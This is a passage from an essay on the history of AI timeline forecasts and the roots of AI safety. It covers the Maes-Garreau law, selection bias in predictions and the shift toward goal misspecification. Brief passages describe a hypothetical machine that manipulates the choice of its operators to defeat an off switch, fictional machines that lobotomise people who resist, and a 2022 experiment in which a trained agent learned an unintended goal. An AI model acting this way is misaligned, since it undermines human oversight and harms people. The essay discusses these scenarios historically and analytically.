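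AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a further check on a later version of the data. If people all expected AI in the year of their own death, a 30-year-old might predict a wait of fifty years and a 60-year-old a wait of twenty, so age and waiting time would be strongly correlated. The actual correlation was −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts notes that the law could still be true of mind uploading, which Maes had studied. Uploading might save the predictor's life, which a human-level machine might not do.

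### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found more support for an old joke that AI is always fifteen to twenty-five years away. One explanation is that this is soon enough to make researchers' work seem important but too distant to embarrass them during their careers. In one group of 62 predictions, 34 per cent placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 39 per cent of the other 33.

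Armstrong and Sotala described these groups as experts and non-experts, and concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. Many people repeated this finding, which was based on a misread spreadsheet. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) that the column Armstrong and Sotala used recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. An expert who gave a model or an argument could end up among the "non-experts", as Warwick did. Moravec, Kurzweil, Good and Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

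Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In the sparse data available, researchers who worked specifically on general intelligence were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Their work may have made them optimistic, but it is at least as likely that optimists chose the work, since few people would devote a career to a machine they did not expect to see in their lifetimes.

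Armstrong and Sotala also compared current predictions with 15 that had already failed, and found that the predicted dates in both groups clustered around twenty years after the prediction. This similarity is weaker evidence against the current predictions than it seems, because the failed ones were bound to include mostly short waits. By 2012, a prediction made in 1985 could have failed if it gave 2005, but not if it gave 2050.

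Their best reason for distrusting the dates is that AI forecasters get little feedback, which is true whatever the spreadsheet shows. People become good at forecasting when they quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI may wait decades and make only a few such predictions in a lifetime.

### Publicity and the forecasts people remember

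Warwick had an obvious reason to seek attention, since he had taken over a small department with too few students. His publisher wanted to sell books, and its advertising was the source of the most dramatic date linked to him, 2007. But these incentives do not prove that he changed his forecast to attract attention. He still gave the same warning in 2019, long after he had stopped running the department. Moravec turned down interviews for years without abandoning his predictions. Publicity therefore better explains which forecasts reached the public than why the forecasters believed them.

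Most of Geraci's evidence of publicity concerns Kurzweil. In 2009 the Tribeca Film Festival accepted a film about him, one of 24 chosen from more than 2,200 entries. That year he also helped found Singularity University, which operated from a NASA research park with money from Google. More than 1,200 people applied for its first 40 places. Kurzweil also spoke to Congress in favour of nanotechnology research. Geraci credits him and other advocates with a doubling of federal spending on it, though scientists and companies had their own reasons to support the funding.

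Researchers inside the field paid less attention. When Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts and found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the books. He recruited them partly through a robotics website, so they were probably keener on such books than most people who build robots.

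This difference creates a selection problem. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 researchers expect a takeover within fifty years, and 25 of them each write one popular book about it. Only 10 of the other 950 each write one about the future of AI. Even if every author is honest, 25 of the 35 books, or about 71 per cent, will then be by authors who predict a takeover, although only 5 per cent of researchers expect one.

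Armstrong and Sotala's collection has the same weakness. *AI timeline predictions*, a post about how they assembled it, calls the list "necessarily incomplete". It contains people who published a prediction, so a researcher who thought nobody could give a sensible date was unlikely to appear. Michie's 1972 poll is valuable because he asked scientists who had not volunteered a forecast, though nobody knows how he chose them.

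Later surveys have not solved the problem. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines a poll that Bostrom used in *Superintelligence*. Only 31 per cent of the people invited to its most recent round replied, and about two thirds of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised. People who attend a conference on superhuman AI are more likely than their colleagues to expect it.

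### When a forecast affects the outcome

Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements about the future of AI depend less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about history. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, with skeptics, who doubt it. The two groups disagree about whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress will speed up, remain steady or stall.

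People were extending growth curves into the future long before the microchip. The American historian Henry Adams saw coal output doubling regularly and proposed a law of acceleration in 1904. He later extended it to human thought and predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Skeptics have made similar mistakes. Theodore Modis, who argued that growth always levels off, fitted a levelling curve to internet use in the early 2000s and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent. In the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

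Fisher and Severini trace a line from Vinge and Kurzweil to Bostrom, Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division. Bostrom rejected the older arguments for the Singularity and relied on expert surveys. Fisher and Severini reply that the experts had probably already absorbed those arguments, so the surveys may reflect the same belief in a more respectable form. This is plausible, but they do not measure how many respondents had read Kurzweil or been influenced by him.

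They go too far in suggesting that these questions may never have scientific answers. For example, METR's study of Anthropic provides evidence about whether AI is speeding up research, although it cannot show what will happen over a century.

Their strongest point is that believing AI is inevitable can help make it so. A company that thinks a rival will certainly build a superhuman machine has a reason to build one first, and its spending then convinces the rival that the race is real. Unlike Wiener's thermostat, which corrects errors, this loop amplifies the belief. A forecast of superhuman AI may therefore attract the money that makes it come true.

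### From a mailing list to a research field

Many of these ideas reached the later field of AI safety through the Extropians, a group that hoped to overcome human limits with technology. *AI Risk & Opportunity* notes that their mailing list started in 1991 and hosted hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others later developed in public.

In October 1999, members of the list discussed Warwick's interview with Salon. Yudkowsky, then 20, wrote that he would not fear the outcome if all of humanity could face the creation of superhuman intelligence with Warwick's enthusiasm. Fehlinger replied with the extracts about labour camps.

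Hal Finney replied to Fehlinger the same day, objecting that Warwick's casting of machines as the villains "smacks of racism". He wrote that people had already run camps like these, and that there was no reason to expect machines as such to be any crueller. He added that a human dictator could create Warwick's world, or people could enslave intelligent machines.

Bostrom's early work drew on the older forecasters. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he took Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, added a higher one of his own, and argued that superhuman AI could arrive in the first third of the 21st century. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to build superhuman AI as soon as possible. He soon became much more worried about its goals, and in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he tried to work out how to give it good ones.

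The influence also reached the companies building AI. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Institute's conference in 2010. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in general AI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had wanted to warn people about the technology, so this is an example of the loop that Fisher and Severini describe.

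People in this circle also ran the test of the Maes-Garreau law. Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Sotala worked at the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in early 2013. They had an interest in showing that forecasts of AI deserved attention, yet they concluded that people should be much less certain of the dates. They also published their data, which let Grace find the mistake.

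### From hostile machines to the wrong goals

Researchers in the new field kept Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's doubts about confinement, Warwick's argument about competition and Moravec's method of comparing computers with brains. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra also used estimates of the brain's computing power to forecast AI, but she concentrated on the cost of training a model, which Moravec's $1,000 figure did not include.

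Forecasters mainly changed their explanation of why machines would take control. Warwick expected more intelligent machines to dominate people and to develop a will to survive. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that a machine could be dangerous without either, if it pursued a badly chosen goal with great skill. Bostrom's paperclip maker would take control only to make more paperclips. This answers Finney's objection, since the machine does not have to be a villain.

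Wiener had warned about badly set goals in 1960, and novelists had done so earlier. *AI Risk & Opportunity* describes Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (1947), in which machines follow an instruction to serve people and guard them from harm. As a result, they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

Good had also seen in 1970 why an off switch might not be enough. A clever machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, then later replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should pay attention to the machine's "motivation". In 1982 he considered building the machine first and asking it to solve the problems of ethics, but people would then have to trust its answers before they knew whether its goals were good.

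If machines naturally seek power, people can only avoid building them, restrain them or join them. But if the danger comes from bad goals, engineers may be able to prevent it by choosing better ones. This second view gave researchers a technical problem to work on, now usually called alignment. It also separated them from Moravec, who thought people should be glad to make way for machine successors. Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not think machines that filled the universe with paperclips would be worthy successors.

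Modern AI systems made the problem harder. Bostrom's paperclip maker has a goal that somebody gave it, but a modern system acquires its goals through training, and these may differ from what its developers rewarded. In an experiment published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game and rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end, because it had learned a different goal even though they had rewarded the right one.
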